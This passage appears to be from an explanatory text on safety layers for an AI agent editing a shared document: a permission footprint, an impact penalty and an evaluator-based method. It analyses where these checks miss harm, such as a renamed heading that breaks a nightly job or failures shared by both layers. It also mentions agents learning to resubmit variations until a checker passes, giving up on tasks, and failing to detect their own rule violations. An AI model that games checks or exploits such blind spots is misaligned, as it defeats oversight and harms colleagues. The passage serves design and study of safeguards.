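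The footprint also makes λ easier to choose, because it widens the range in which the agent edits the paragraph from between about 0.67 and 8 to between 0.2 and 8. If the reward for the plan that deletes *b* rose to 40, no value of λ would work without the footprint, but the range with it would still be 0.2 to 8.

A designer could use CCO to adjust λ, because the colleague can tolerate an overlong log entry now and then. The notes *n* and the backup *b* belong under the footprint, since losing either even once may be unacceptable. If the agent trains with the checker running, the designer also has to decide how much to penalize a refusal. With no penalty, training may teach the agent to keep submitting variations until one passes. With a large penalty and a small task reward, the agent may stop trying, as the theorem-proving model did.

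Several problems remain.

| Event | Footprint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds 10,000 log entries | Allows it | Discourages it |
| The colleague asks the agent to delete old notes | Blocks it until someone widens the footprint | Doesn't help |
| The edit introduces a factual error | Allows it | Counts only the amount of text changed |
| The agent renames a heading that a nightly job looks for | Allows it | Counts one small change |

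### When both layers miss the same harm

The renamed heading is the most troubling case. If the nightly job publishes whatever appears under "Results" in the draft, and the agent changes that heading to "Findings", the job publishes an empty page. The agent was allowed to edit *d* and changed only one word. Both layers describe the workspace by files and amounts of change, and neither records what relies on the heading. Raising λ doesn't help, because a harmless one-word edit receives the same penalty.

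CCO has the same weakness if its evaluators can't distinguish a harmful action from the default. Let *B* be the most the agent can gain over the default, and let κ be the smallest penalty for any harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that a weight of *B*/κ is enough to prevent every loss. If *B* is 0.6, the required weight is 0.3 when κ is 2 and 30 when κ is 0.02. When κ is 0, no weight is enough. The agent in the earlier example would delete a backup in every round while λ kept rising without effect. The 10% bound would no longer apply, because it requires every action other than the default to have a penalty above zero.

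Two layers also look safer than they are when they miss the same harmful plans. Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar overlapping failures between agents. Suppose the footprint misses 5% of harmful plans and the penalty misses 10%. If these failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful plans get past both layers, but if the penalty misses every plan that the footprint misses, 5% get past both.

Adding another judge helps only if it has different evidence or can detect different things. Li and Shi had a model check its own runs for rule violations. Even when given the rule, it almost never detected that it had overwritten a file without reading it first, and larger models did no better. A simple record of which files the agent has opened would catch every such violation.

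For the renamed heading, the system could run the nightly job on the agent's private copy before releasing the changes. If the published page comes out empty, the checker rejects the edit, even though nobody listed the heading as protected. Someone still has to know the job exists and include it in the test. The test would not protect a colleague who searches the draft for "Results" by hand, because no program in the workspace performs that search.
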